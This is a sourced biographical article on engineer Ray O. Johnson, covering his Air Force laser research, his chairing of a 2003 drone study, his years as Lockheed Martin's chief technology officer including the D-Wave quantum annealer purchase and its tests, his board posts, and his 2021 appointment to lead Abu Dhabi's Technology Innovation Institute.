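# Ray O. Johnson's career, from the US Air Force to the Technology Innovation Institute

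## Who is Ray O. Johnson, and what did he do before Lockheed Martin?

Ray O. Johnson is an American engineer and executive. He spent 21 years in the US Air Force and was chief technology officer of the arms maker Lockheed Martin from 2006 to 2015. From August 2021 to May 2024 he ran the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Abu Dhabi research institute that makes the Falcon language models. Most public information about him comes from short biographies by organisations he worked for or advised, and these biographies sometimes conflict.

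The table lists his main posts. For jobs from 1996 onward, it uses the months and years published by Rigetti Computing, a quantum computer maker on whose board he sits.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1975 to 1995 or 1996 | US Air Force, the last 12 years or so as an officer |
| January 1996 to June 2005 | Senior vice president and business unit general manager, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) |
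| 2001 to 2005 | Member, Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, alongside his job at SAIC |
| June 2005 to July 2006 | Senior vice president and chief operating officer, Modern Technology Solutions |
| July 2006 to February 2015 | Senior vice president and chief technology officer, Lockheed Martin |
| June 2015 to July 2020 | Executive in residence (an experienced manager who advises a venture capital firm and its companies), Bessemer Venture Partners |
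| August 2019 to the present | Director, Rigetti Computing |
| July 2020 to the present | Operating partner (a member of the firm who helps its companies with management), Bessemer Venture Partners |
| August 2021 to May 2024 | Chief executive, Technology Innovation Institute |

### The Air Force years

Johnson grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, according to *Johnson to be inducted into CEAT Hall of Fame at OSU* (2010), a press release from Oklahoma State University, where he earned his first degree. Sources differ on how long he then served in the Air Force. *Remaining Involved* (Keith, 2018), a profile in the magazine of the university's engineering college, gives 21 years. *Ray O. Johnson*, a biography on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, gives only 12, but these are years "as an officer".

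Both figures can be right if Johnson joined as an enlisted airman and became an officer after graduating. An Air Force officer needs a degree, and Johnson finished his, in electrical engineering, in 1984, with the military paying for it. Twelve years as an officer would then have ended in 1996. The other nine or so, some of them spent as a student, would have begun in 1975, the year that circulates, without a source, for his entry into the service.

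Johnson's rank in 1987 is consistent with enlisted service before he became an officer. The Air Force Institute of Technology (1988), the service's graduate school, includes a "Lt R.O. Johnson" in its list of 1987 theses. Lieutenants normally make captain about four years after commissioning, so he was probably not commissioned well before 1984. Keith also writes of Johnson "retiring", and an American military pension normally takes 20 years to earn, so 12 years alone would not usually have been enough. Neither Keith nor The Org mentions enlisted service, however, so it remains an inference.

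Sources differ slightly on when Johnson retired from the Air Force. Keith gives 1995, other accounts give 1996, and Rigetti Computing lists him at SAIC from January 1996. Officers often save leave for the end of their service and start a civilian job before their official retirement date. Johnson may have stopped work in late 1995 and formally retired in early 1996, which would fit all of these dates, but this is a guess.

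Accounts of his Air Force career usually list four commands, without dates: Tactical Air Command, which flew the fighters; Electronic Security Command, which handled signals intelligence; Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers and missiles; and Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment. The Air Force created Materiel Command only in 1992, so he must have served there in his final years in uniform.

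Bessemer Venture Partners' *Ray Johnson* gives the fullest description of the work. It lists communications and electronics, command and control, the design and analysis of laser systems, research on electro-optics (devices that convert between light and electrical signals), and survivability (the study of how aircraft and other systems avoid being hit or keep working after a hit). It gives no ranks, units or years. His two theses, both on lasers, are better documented.

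### Two theses on laser chemistry

Johnson earned a master's degree in 1987 and a doctorate in 1993, both at the Air Force Institute of Technology in Ohio. His master's thesis, written when he was a lieutenant, examined how energy transfers between excited oxygen and iodine monofluoride, a molecule of one iodine and one fluorine atom. The institute printed only the author's initials, but the year, degree course and subject all match Johnson. The Air Force Weapons Laboratory sponsored the thesis, one of 12 it backed that year out of the institute's 421.

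Chemical lasers interested the laboratory because they draw their energy from a chemical reaction and need no large electrical supply, which is an advantage in an airborne weapon. *A Review of Studies Investigating a Potential Chemical Laser Pumping Scheme* (Whitefield, 1984) had surveyed the evidence for one such design, in which a reaction produces oxygen molecules in a long-lived excited state. These molecules collide with iodine monofluoride and transfer their energy to it, and the iodine monofluoride then emits that energy as laser light. Whether such a laser can work depends on how efficient the transfer is.

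Johnson (1993) turned to a related problem in *Excited Atomic Bromine Energy Transfer and Quenching Mechanisms*. Another thesis from the institute, *Singlet Oxygen Excitation of Atomic Bromine*, explains that the chemical oxygen iodine laser already worked by passing energy from excited oxygen to iodine atoms, and that a similar laser using bromine atoms, emitting infrared light at 2.7 micrometres, seemed possible. Its prospects depended on how fast energy moved between the gases inside it.

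"Quenching" is one way of losing that energy: an excited atom collides with something and gives up its energy without emitting the light that the laser needs. Johnson measured how strongly different gases quench excited bromine. He tested the rare gases and 18 others, among them nitrogen, oxygen, hydrogen, carbon dioxide and hydrogen chloride, and compared each with molecular bromine. His method was steady-state photolysis, in which a constant light source keeps splitting bromine molecules and so keeps producing excited atoms. Production and loss soon balance, and the atoms glow at a constant level. When a quenching gas enters, the glow weakens. If collisions with molecular bromine are the only other important loss, the relation in its simplest form is

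I₀ / I = 1 + (k / k_Br₂) × ([gas] / [Br₂])

where I₀ is the glow without the added gas, I the glow with it, k and k_Br₂ the quenching rates of the gas and of molecular bromine, and the square brackets stand for concentrations. A plot of the left side against the ratio of concentrations gives a straight line, and its slope is the relative rate.

Very weak quenching can be hard to detect with this approach because excited atoms also drift out of the observed region, and some lose their energy in collisions of three particles at once. Johnson examined both effects to find the slowest rate his apparatus could detect. For seven of the gases, he also measured how the rate changed between 300 and 420 kelvin (roughly 27 to 147 °C).

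His biographies all say his doctorate was in electrical engineering, but the dissertation's catalogue number contains ENP, the symbol for the physics department in the institute's 1987 directory. Both can be true, since a student can earn a degree in one field under supervisors in another. The research itself, however, was in physical chemistry.

### SAIC and the Scientific Advisory Board

Johnson next joined SAIC, then an employee-owned company that sold research, engineering and computing services, mainly to the Pentagon and other federal agencies. Rigetti Computing lists a single title for his more than nine years there, senior vice president and business unit general manager. He probably rose through several positions, because Oklahoma State University refers to "a variety of executive positions". By the end he ran the advanced concepts unit. His biographers don't say what the unit made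 or studied, or who its customers were.

Johnson also served from 2001 to 2005 on the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a group of outside scientists and engineers who advise the service's secretary and chief of staff. In 2003 the board studied unmanned aircraft, which American forces had just used in Afghanistan and Iraq. According to the membership list in the board's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Perspective* (2003), Johnson chaired the study and Malcolm O'Neill, a retired Army lieutenant general, was his deputy.

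As chairman, he led the executive panel, which oversaw three other panels and combined their results. One worked on missions and one on the aircraft. The third, led by Greg Zacharias, covered "mission management", the board's term for autonomous software and the displays and controls people use to supervise it. The findings on autonomy therefore started in a panel that Johnson did not lead. According to a notice in the report, they are the committee's views and not official Air Force policy.

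### What the 2003 study recommended

The committee began with the effects that Air Force planners wanted but could not yet achieve. It derived 27 missions from these in which drones might help, ranked them by danger and complexity, and picked the ten most valuable. Three aircraft in service or development could contribute to five of the ten: Predator, which by then carried missiles; Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone; and the UCAV, an experimental combat aircraft. With three more types, the fleet could help in 26 of the 27 missions. It is less clear how many missions the first three could help in without the others, since the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board printed 14, 16 and 17 in different places.

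Six recommendations followed:

1. Keep buying Predator and Global Hawk and keep developing the UCAV, adding new abilities in stages.
2. Start research and comparative analysis on two large drones able to survive deep in hostile airspace, one for surveillance and one for strikes.
3. Set up a research programme on autonomy and on how people work with it, and build a testbed for the results.
4. Agree an architecture and standards that let drones, crewed aircraft and space systems operate together.
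5. Pursue research on small drones.
6. Demonstrate specific abilities in the near and medium term.

The third recommendation rested on the committee's main technical judgement, which was that automatic flight control was largely solved but software that could manage a whole mission was not. The lack of such software limited both what a drone could do and how many drones one person could supervise. The board had asked for work on the subject in 1996, but little had happened. Experts also disagreed about how many aircraft one operator should handle, and their advice varied by a factor of more than a hundred.

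The Air Force still relied on tightly scripted missions. The committee wanted drones that could perceive their surroundings, revise their plans when conditions changed, diagnose their own faults and coordinate with each other. But it argued that thirty years of research had shown that automating whatever engineers could and leaving the rest to a human does not work. It called for research into which tasks to automate, how an operator can take back control quickly, and how people can learn to predict an autonomous system and trust it to the right degree. It left for later work the question of how to keep positive control of weapons as the aircraft became more autonomous.

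Accident records partly supported the argument. Human factors had played a part in 76 per cent of Predator accidents and 59 per cent of those involving Pioneer, an older drone. The committee traced 62 per cent of Predator accidents at least partly to the interface between operator and machine. These figures show that the existing controls were poor, but they do not by themselves show that more autonomy would have prevented the crashes, so the committee asked for tests with objective measures of performance, workload and software reliability.

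Limited bandwidth was a second reason to put more software on board. One Global Hawk could need about 100 megabits per second, enough to fill most of the available military links. Nearly all of that was raw sensor data, and commands to the aircraft took less than one per cent. The committee estimated that the load could fall to a thousandth of a megabit per second if a drone could recognise targets itself and send only the results. But a drone that makes its own decisions may need a great deal of information from elsewhere, and other users may want the raw images anyway. The committee left the right balance to further analysis.

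The mission management panel proposed that the Air Force's chief scientist adopt its research priorities and arrange funding with DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research. The panel thought existing autonomy programmes were often too broad or missed the parts that mattered for drones.

The case for buying more aircraft was weaker. The committee found that a drone built to the same standards as a crewed aircraft would cost about as much to produce, since leaving out the pilot's equipment saved only 5 to 10 per cent. It expected drones to be cheaper to operate, mainly because crews could train in simulators, but conceded that the data were limited. It had not analysed the cost of the proposed new drones in depth, or compared them with crewed aircraft and satellites that might do the same jobs. That is presumably why the committee, in its second recommendation, asked for analysis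 before any purchase.

### Modern Technology Solutions

Johnson left SAIC in June 2005, and his time on the board ended the same year. Aviation Week's undated trade notice *Modern Technology Solutions* records his appointment as senior vice president and chief operating officer of that company, in Alexandria, Virginia. The company supplied engineering and technical services to defence programmes. The Org describes both it and SAIC as large defence contractors, though the description fits SAIC better. Johnson oversaw all of the company's operations, after years of running one unit of a much bigger firm. He held the post for about a year, until Lockheed Martin hired him in July 2006.

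## What did he do as Lockheed Martin's chief technology officer?

Johnson became Lockheed Martin's chief technology officer in 2006, after the retirement of Malcolm O'Neill, who had been his deputy on the 2003 drone study. Rigetti Computing dates the job from July, but the trade magazine Flight International didn't report the appointment until October. Johnson may have joined in July and taken over from O'Neill later, or the magazine may have reported the news late. He started as a vice president, one rank lower than Rigetti's list and Keith's profile suggest. Lockheed Martin promoted him to senior vice president in February 2007, in a reorganisation that also put him in charge of a unit called Advanced Concepts.

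### What the post covered

By December 2014, Johnson's post covered technology, engineering, production, supply chain operations and programme management, according to the University of Maryland's *Lockheed Martin's Ray O. Johnson to Speak at College's Winter Commencement*. He also led Advanced Technology Laboratories, which worked on "generation-after-next" technology, and the Center for Innovation, which ran experiments and analyses with customers and other companies. The Center had come to him along with Advanced Concepts.

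The university counted more than 72,000 employees and about 4,000 programmes in these areas. An earlier notice, the University of Maryland's *Lockheed CTO to Address Graduates*, gives 65,000 employees. Johnson told Congress in 2012 that 62,000 of the company's 120,000 employees were engineers, scientists and IT specialists. The number rose to 72,000 while the company shrank to about 112,000 people, probably because the later count included more kinds of work than the earlier notice, which mentions only technology and engineering.

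Almost two-thirds of the company cannot have worked for Johnson in the ordinary sense. Lockheed Martin had several business areas, each with its own managers and engineers. A vice president in one of them, Mission Systems and Training, led more than 6,000 engineers and set the area's research strategy, according to Lockheed Martin (2015). The company also had five corporate councils, for engineering and technology, production, programme management, supply chain, and sustainment (keeping equipment in service). Johnson's role was probably to coordinate in a similar way. He could set common methods and oversee recruitment and training, but the business areas employed most of the people and ran the programmes.

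### Inventors outside the company

In a lecture reported in the University of Maryland's *Johnson Stresses Corporate-University Partnership* (2007), Johnson defined invention as developing an idea or discovering a fact, and innovation as applying that knowledge. He argued that Lockheed Martin was an organisation of innovators that needed inventors as partners, and that it would find a wider variety of them in university laboratories and small companies than it could employ itself.

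He made the same case to a House subcommittee on 1 August 2012, according to the hearing transcript, *The Relationship Between Business and Research Universities* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2012). Lockheed Martin planned to give universities only about $20 million for research that year, roughly 0.04 per cent of its 2014 sales. Dow Chemical, which also testified, had committed $25 million a year for ten years. Johnson wanted fewer and larger partnerships, in fields such as nanotechnology, advanced materials and cybersecurity. He conceded that when the company cut costs, it sometimes chose spending with a quicker return over university research.

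Johnson asked Congress for stable research funding, better science education and a permanent, preferably more generous, tax credit for research and development. He saw little role for the government in disputes over intellectual property. He told the subcommittee that companies had often demanded to own the results of research they paid for when they needed only the right to use them. The chairman, Mo Brooks, asked whether scarce federal money should go to research or benefit programmes. Johnson defended research as a source of growth but did not say what the government should cut to pay for it.

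### The D-Wave purchase

Lockheed Martin's best-known technology purchase of these years followed his model, since it involved a small company and a university. On 25 May 2011 D-Wave Systems, a Canadian firm, announced that Lockheed Martin had agreed to buy one of its quantum computers, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *D-Wave sells first commercial quantum computer to Lockheed Martin* (2011). IEEE Spectrum's *A First for Quantum Computing* gives a reported price of $10 million. According to *D-Wave sells first commercial quantum computer* (2011), this apparently included several years of maintenance and other services. Lockheed Martin had spent a year reviewing the machine. It is unclear how much of the decision was Johnson's, but he became its main public advocate.

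The D-Wave One had 128 quantum bits, or qubits, and was a quantum annealer, a special-purpose machine that searches for good solutions to optimisation problems. Each qubit is a superconducting loop whose current can run in either direction, or in a quantum superposition of both. If s = +1 stands for one direction and s = −1 for the other, the machine looks for the arrangement of all the qubits that gives the lowest value of

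E = −Σ hᵢsᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

Here E is the energy. The user describes the problem by choosing the numbers h, which push single qubits towards one direction, and J, which link pairs of qubits. A run begins with every qubit in an equal mixture of both directions. The machine then gradually weakens the field that maintains this mixture and strengthens the user's settings, until the qubits settle into one arrangement. In principle, they can tunnel through energy barriers that a classical search would have to climb over. They can still settle into the wrong arrangement, so users repeat the run many times.

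Lockheed Martin hoped to cut the cost of testing aircraft controls and other systems that combine software with physical hardware. Engineers would have to write the search for a fault as an energy of this kind that is lowest at a combination of conditions that makes the software fail. In a magazine article reposted as steve.blog's *Hot off the press* (2014), Johnson said that testing every condition a system may meet is very difficult, and that superposition lets the machine handle many conditions at once. This is a common simplification, because each run returns only one arrangement even though the qubits can be in a superposition of all of them. The machine is faster only if it reaches the right arrangement often enough.

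Outside experts were doubtful from the start. D-Wave had just shown quantum behaviour in a group of eight qubits, at temperatures too low for heat to explain it. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in *First Commercial Quantum Computer Is Sold* that there was an "enormous gap" between this result and a 128-qubit chip that could outperform a conventional computer at a useful task. He added that a sale to a famous company did not mean the machine worked. D-Wave had not shown that its qubits were entangled, and its founder declined to publish figures on speed.

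The machine went to the University of Southern California (USC), which opened a joint centre with Lockheed Martin in October 2011, but Lockheed Martin still owned the machine. In Viramontes-Brody's *A Quantum Leap in Computing*, Daniel Lidar, the centre's scientific director, acknowledged that many researchers doubted the chip's quantum powers. He made settling the controversy one of the centre's aims.

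Before that question was answered, Johnson told Quentin Hardy of The New York Times in March 2013 that a revolution had begun. The website Afflictor used the remark to title an excerpt, *This Is A Revolution Not Unlike The Early Days Of Computing*. Johnson planned to use the machine to create and test radar, space and aircraft systems. Smithsonian Magazine's *Lockheed Martin Has Crazy-Fast Quantum Computers And Plans on Actually Using Them* described one possible use, which was to find out instantly how the millions of lines of software in a satellite network would react to a solar burst or the pulse from a nuclear explosion. Such an analysis could take weeks, if it was possible at all. In a longer copy of his article, posted to a mailing list as *Quantum Computers*, Hardy wrote that the machine might solve some problems "millions of times faster" if the design performed as the two companies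 expected.

### The 2014 test

*Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (Rønnow, Wang and colleagues, 2014) gave the first thorough answer. It compared ordinary processors with the USC centre's next machine, a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits out of 512. Lidar was one of the team and Lockheed Martin paid part of the cost, so a wish to embarrass the machine's owner probably doesn't explain the result.

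They defined speedup as a ratio:

S(N) = C(N) / Q(N)

where C is the time a classical computer takes on a problem with N variables and Q the time the quantum device takes. A device can be quick on small problems for many reasons, so they wanted to know whether the ratio grows with N. Their main classical rival was simulated annealing, a program that imitates slow cooling and uses random changes to escape from poor solutions.

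The problems were "spin glasses", networks in which random links pull the variables in conflicting directions. An exact algorithm first found the true lowest energy of each one. The team then ran the annealer at least 1,000 times per problem and counted how often it succeeded. If a single run succeeds with probability s, the number of runs needed to find the answer at least once with 99 per cent probability is

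R = log(1 − 0.99) / log(1 − s)

rounded up. For example, a success rate of 5 per cent means 90 runs. At 20 microseconds each, the shortest run the machine allowed, these take 1.8 milliseconds.

A larger problem uses more of the chip's qubits, which all work at the same time, while the ordinary processor stays the same size. To avoid counting this as a speedup, Rønnow and colleagues divided the classical time by N, as if the classical processor had grown too. The 20-microsecond minimum was also longer than ideal at every size they tested. This wasted proportionally more time on small problems, so the chip's running time seemed to grow more slowly than it really did. They therefore treated the measured speedup as an upper limit.

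Even so, the team found no speedup across the whole set of problems. The ratio mostly rose at first but fell at larger sizes, which means that the D-Wave's run time was growing faster than simulated annealing's. On individual problems, the D-Wave was sometimes up to ten times faster, but in many cases at least a hundred times slower. For the simplest type of link, there was a hint of a D-Wave advantage on some problems, but the excessive run time might also explain it. With programming and readout included, the D-Wave performed about as well as a single ordinary processor on large problems with the finest gradations of link strength.

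The test did not support the hopes of 2013, but it covered only one family of artificial problems, and the team warned that these might not be the most relevant to practical uses. It did not include fault-finding in aircraft software. It also could not show whether there was no advantage or whether noise and calibration errors had hidden one.

### Quantum annealing since then

Later machines compared better with some classical methods. *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) describes specially built problems on which a D-Wave machine's running time grew more slowly than that of simulated annealing. But another classical program, which imitates quantum annealing on an ordinary computer, scaled better than both.

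*Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing* (2024), also involving Lidar, reported a stronger result. With error suppression, the annealer scaled better at finding answers close to the best one than parallel tempering with cluster moves, which the team considered the best general classical method. The team said an advantage in finding exact solutions had "remained elusive". The approximate result was soon challenged too. *Linear-time classical approximate optimization of cubic-lattice classical spin glasses* (2025) cites a paper from the same year entitled *Closing the quantum-classical scaling gap in approximate optimization*.

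D-Wave's boldest recent claim comes from King and colleagues, who used its Advantage2 processor to simulate how quantum magnets change over a few billionths of a second. They argued that classical computers could not do the same for the largest systems with comparable resources. In *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, Mauron and Carleo (2025) then simulated one type of system with up to 128 spins on classical hardware, with errors below 7 per cent. Another group made progress with tensor networks, a compressed way of describing quantum states. In a comment published in April 2025, D-Wave acknowledged that the tensor-network work narrowed its claim but denied that the work overturned it.

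The range has narrowed further since. Wiersema (2026), in *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo*, came close to the annealer's accuracy on all four types of system in the experiment, in runs of 7 and 20 nanoseconds, though one type remained difficult at larger sizes. D-Wave's claim is safest for the bigger systems and the runs of up to 40 nanoseconds that its experiment also included. *Quantum Annealing* (2026), a review of the field, points out that a machine can show real quantum effects without solving optimisation problems faster in practice, so even if the claim holds, it is little evidence about Johnson's plans. None of these experiments tested aircraft or satellite software.

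### Lasers, energy and new business models

Johnson also promoted technologies closer to the company's usual business. In December 2014 he told The Washington Post that laser systems could be among the top military purchases within five years, according to Executive Mosaic, a publisher for government contractors. He had researched lasers in the Air Force, but his forecast was not neutral because Lockheed Martin hoped to sell them. He was more guarded about energy. In a remark to The Wall Street Journal quoted by Wash100, he said the result could be "a very large commercial market" if the technology developed. The ARCS Foundation, an education charity he had advised, credits him with leading work on stealth, autonomy and robotics, and directed energy, but names no specific system.

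*Tools for Managing Early-Stage Business Model Innovation*, a 2013 article by Johnson and his colleague John Evans, describes how the company judged ideas for new markets before anyone could estimate their profits. Johnson and Evans argued that standard financial measures are of little use for early ideas that require a different way of doing business. The company's method had two stages. The first was a modified comparison of risk and return. The second gave the idea an "Innovation Readiness Level", modelled on the technology readiness levels by which engineers rate how close a device is to use. This level rated how ready the organisation was to run the new business and how much strain the change would cause, as a stand-in for the investment and risk involved.

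Lockheed Martin used the method on thousands of ideas from employees and the public, which markedly improved its portfolio, according to R&D Today. That judgement seems to come from the company itself, and a fair test would compare these ideas with ideas chosen another way.

Outside the company, Johnson helped to create the USA Science and Engineering Festival, first held in Washington in October 2010, and later chaired its advisory board. The engineering dean at Oklahoma State University credited him with starting the festival, though in a press release about an award to Johnson. He also sat on the board of Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that ran Sandia National Laboratories, a government nuclear weapons laboratory.

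### Retirement and successors

Keith writes that in Johnson's last three years, Lockheed Martin had the best operational performance "in its 104-year history". This is hard to check because Keith does not define operational performance, and because the company in its present form dates from a 1995 merger, so the comparison would have to include its predecessors. According to the company's releases, sales rose from $39.6 billion in 2006 to $45.6 billion in 2014 while the workforce fell from about 140,000 to 112,000, so sales per employee rose from roughly $283,000 to $407,000. This increase is consistent with Keith's claim but does not establish it, because it covers eight years rather than three, and inflation, subcontracting and the sale of businesses can all raise sales per employee. It also does not show how much Johnson contributed.

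Johnson retired on 1 February 2015, and on 18 February Lockheed Martin split his job between two people. Rod Makoske became senior vice president for corporate engineering, technology and operations. He took over engineering, production, supply chain and programme management, and the recruitment and development of technical staff. Keoki Jackson became chief technology officer, in charge of advanced technology strategy and research ties with universities, other companies and the government. Jackson was a vice president, so only Makoske's job kept the seniority of Johnson's old post.

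## How did he go from Lockheed Martin to the Technology Innovation Institute?

For six and a half years after leaving Lockheed Martin, Johnson mostly advised companies instead of running one. He worked with the venture capital firm Bessemer Venture Partners and joined the boards of several young companies, most of them still trying to bring a new technology to market. In August 2021, TII made him its first chief executive.

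### Bessemer Venture Partners

Bessemer buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them at a profit, often after the companies go public. Keith describes it as perhaps the oldest venture capital firm in the United States, with a focus on consumer and health care technology. Johnson had worked in neither field, but he knew engineering and large operations, which founders of young companies often don't.

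Johnson joined Bessemer as an executive in residence in June 2015. People in this role, which is usually temporary, give advice, assess possible investments and sometimes go on to run one of the firm's companies. In July 2020 he became an operating partner. This is usually a longer-term post that mostly involves helping companies after the firm has invested in them, for example to hire managers, organise production or find customers. But Johnson had told Keith in 2018 that he already sat on the boards of Bessemer's companies and helped "from an operational point of view", so the new title may not have changed his work much.

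Neither post normally comes with a vote on the firm's investments. Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company whose board he joined in 2021, credits him in a biography with driving "strategic investments" at Bessemer. He may well propose or assess investments, but Rigetti Computing's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2024) names the nine people who made investment and voting decisions for the Bessemer funds that owned its shares, and Johnson was not one of them.

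It is unclear how many of his other posts came through Bessemer. The first did not, because he took it two months before he joined the firm.

### QxBranch

That first post was at QxBranch, a Washington, D.C., start-up founded in 2014. Washington Technology's *QxBranch adds former Lockheed CTO to board* (2015) reported his appointment on 15 April, ten weeks after he retired. QxBranch wrote forecasting and optimisation software for both quantum and ordinary computers, for customers in fields such as finance, insurance and energy.

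Johnson already knew the business. According to the ARCS Foundation, QxBranch was a partner of Lockheed Martin and used the company's D-Wave Two, the successor to the machine he had promoted as chief technology officer. (The foundation's biography carries a date in October 2013, but it mentions his retirement in February 2015, so the date must be wrong or left over from an earlier version.)

Michael Brett, the chief executive of QxBranch, wanted Johnson for his understanding of the technology and his contacts at the top of companies and governments. Mehta reports in *Former Lockheed CTO Ray Johnson Joins QxBranch Board; Michael Brett Comments* that Johnson hoped to help the start-up find investors and customers. Keith calls him an "executive director" of QxBranch, which would normally mean that he also worked in its management, but the 2015 reports mention only a seat on the board. By July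 2019 he was its chair.

### Rigetti Computing

Rigetti Computing, in California, sells access to its quantum computers over the internet. Its machines are general-purpose and carry out a sequence of operations, unlike D-Wave's annealers. On 11 July 2019 it announced that it had bought QxBranch, paying entirely in shares. Rigetti's founder, Chad Rigetti, wanted to combine his company's hardware with QxBranch's applications.

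In the same announcement, Rigetti Computing (2019) also said that Johnson would join its board as an independent director. He joined in August, according to the company's later filings. The purchase therefore almost certainly led to the directorship, although Rigetti did not describe the seat as a condition of the deal.

On 2 March 2022 Rigetti became a listed company by merging with Supernova Partners Acquisition Company II, a shell company that had raised money on the stock market to merge with a private business. Johnson, who had been running TII for seven months, moved to the new company's board.

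At first he chaired the compensation committee, which sets the pay of executives and directors. Michael Clifton, an investor who had been Supernova's chief financial officer, replaced him in March 2023, but Johnson stayed on as a member. Rigetti Computing's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him as chair of the compensation committee again and as a member of the audit committee, which oversees the accounts. The board also classes him as an "audit committee financial expert", a term from American securities rules.

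Rigetti's directors are divided into three groups, each elected in a different year for a three-year term. Johnson's term was due to end in 2026. According to Rigetti Computing's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2025), the board moved him to the group up for election in 2025 to even out the groups after another director, Cathy McCarthy, decided not to stand again that year. If elected, he would serve until 2028.

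Rigetti's shareholders elected Johnson as a director on 10 June 2025. Rigetti Computing (2025) reported 50,760,325 votes for him and 7,179,322 withheld, so he won about 88 per cent of the votes cast. He was never likely to lose, because two candidates stood for two seats and withheld votes had no effect. Shareholders voted only about a fifth of Rigetti's shares in the election. Brokers held another 88,166,512 shares that counted towards attendance, but they could not vote these on directors without their clients' instructions.

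Under the pay scale that took effect in April 2025, a director with Johnson's current committee posts earns $65,000 a year in cash and receives shares worth $167,500. In April 2026 he held 490,209 shares, or less than 1 per cent of the company, including those he could soon acquire.

### Independence and related transactions

Johnson kept his board seat at Rigetti throughout his time at TII, which had its own quantum research centre. Rigetti's April 2024 proxy statement, a document sent to shareholders before a meeting, lists him as TII's chief executive and an operating partner at Bessemer. It also lists him as a director of Xanadu Quantum Technologies, a Canadian maker of quantum computers, but the 2025 and 2026 statements omit that directorship.

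Rigetti's board judged Johnson independent under Nasdaq rules in all three years, meaning it found no relationship that would interfere with his independent judgement as a director. The board relied on information the directors provided about their own backgrounds, jobs and affiliations.

Under Rigetti's policy on related transactions, its audit committee or another independent group of directors must review any deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director or a shareholder with more than 5 per cent of the votes has a material interest. The 2024 statement discloses share purchases by Bessemer's funds, which then held 13 per cent of Rigetti. None of the three statements lists a transaction with TII.

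Each Rigetti director attended at least three-quarters of their board and committee meetings in 2023 and 2024, so Johnson's job in Abu Dhabi did not keep him away from most of them.

### Nuclear and gas power

Johnson's energy posts were advisory. Terrestrial Energy (2015) announced on 5 August that year that he had joined its international advisory board. The company was developing a small nuclear reactor whose fuel is dissolved in molten salt, which also carries away the heat. The salt stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so the reactor does not need the thick pressure vessel of a conventional water-cooled reactor.

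ExecutiveBiz reported that Johnson wanted to help bring the reactor to market. In July 2026 Terrestrial Energy (2026), by then listed on Nasdaq, was still working towards commercial deployment.

He was more confident about the design when he spoke to Keith in 2018, calling the process "non-proliferable and very safe". "Non-proliferable" is an overstatement. A reactor that runs on low-enriched uranium always produces some plutonium, although a design can make it harder to extract.

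By 2018 he was also advising 8 Rivers, the company that developed the Allam Cycle, a way of generating electricity from natural gas. An Allam plant burns the gas in nearly pure oxygen, so the exhaust is almost entirely carbon dioxide and water. The plant recirculates most of the carbon dioxide at high pressure to drive the turbine, and the surplus comes out nearly pure. A conventional gas plant burns its fuel in air, which leaves the carbon dioxide mixed with a lot of nitrogen and expensive to separate.

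Johnson recommended the process to "energy states like Oklahoma and Texas" as a way to use gas without the carbon dioxide emissions. The process avoids those emissions only if someone stores the surplus permanently, and his claim leaves out any methane that escapes before the gas reaches the plant.

### Cyber risk

Johnson joined the board of Envelop Risk, which analysed cybersecurity risks, through his work at QxBranch. QxBranch and New Nordic Advisors had just invested in Envelop when Keith interviewed him in 2018. Rigetti bought QxBranch the following year but did not acquire its stake in Envelop.

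He also joined the board of Assured Enterprises, a cybersecurity company. Defense Daily's undated *Former Lockheed Martin CTO Elected To Assured Enterprises Inc. Board Of Directors* describes his time at Lockheed Martin as recent and mentions no later job, so he was probably elected in 2015 or soon after. It is not clear when he left either board.

### Supersonic aircraft

Boom Supersonic, which was closer to his old business, announced in January 2020 that Johnson had joined its advisory board. The company wanted to bring back supersonic passenger flights with an airliner called Overture, and was first building a smaller aircraft, XB-1, to test the technology. In State Aviation Journal's *Boom Supersonic Adds Former Lockheed Martin CTO Ray O. Johnson*, founder Blake Scholl linked the appointment to the company's growing need for expertise as it moved towards completing XB-1.

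Boom was tiny compared with Lockheed Martin. Aviation Today (2020) reported that 86 engineers worked on XB-1, supported by 286 partners and suppliers. It gave the aircraft's intended speed as Mach 2.2, more than twice the speed of sound. Boom unveiled the finished aircraft in October 2020.

Johnson moved up to Boom's board of directors soon afterwards. On 28 January, AIN's *Boom Expands Leadership Team* (2021) reported his appointment and that of two other directors. Boom Supersonic (2021) also mentioned a new agreement with the US Air Force to explore a version of Overture to transport senior officials. Johnson had spent most of his career in the Air Force or selling to it, but Boom did not connect his appointment with the agreement.

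### A laboratory, a university and a company in Bangkok

Three of Johnson's other posts were outside these fields. By 2018 he sat on the board of visitors of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre near Chicago, advising its managers on scientific questions and long-term goals. An undated profile on The Org describes him as a business and strategy consultant and a Professor of the Practice at the University of Maryland, a title universities give to people with professional rather than academic careers. The profile mentions Boom but not TII, so it was probably written before August 2021.

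He also told Keith that he worked with a technology company in Bangkok, but did not name it. He aimed to help it create three new lines of business with the potential to grow by $1 billion in five years. It is not known whether any succeeded.

### The appointment in Abu Dhabi

TII announced Johnson's appointment on 2 August 2021. The institute does applied research and belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the Abu Dhabi government body in charge of the emirate's research and development in advanced technology. ATRC's secretary general was Faisal Al Bannai, an Emirati businessman who had founded the phone retailer Axiom Telecom and the cybersecurity company DarkMatter.

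The institute was still new. Johnson dated its start to November 2020, nine months before he arrived. It already had more than 375 researchers, scientists and engineers, according to the Technology Innovation Institute, and seven research centres:

- quantum research
- autonomous robotics
- cryptography
- advanced materials
- digital security
- directed energy
- secure systems

None of the seven was devoted to artificial intelligence, the field TII later became best known for. Several matched Johnson's experience. He had chaired a study of unmanned aircraft, sat on the boards of two quantum computing companies and researched lasers, which are a form of directed energy.

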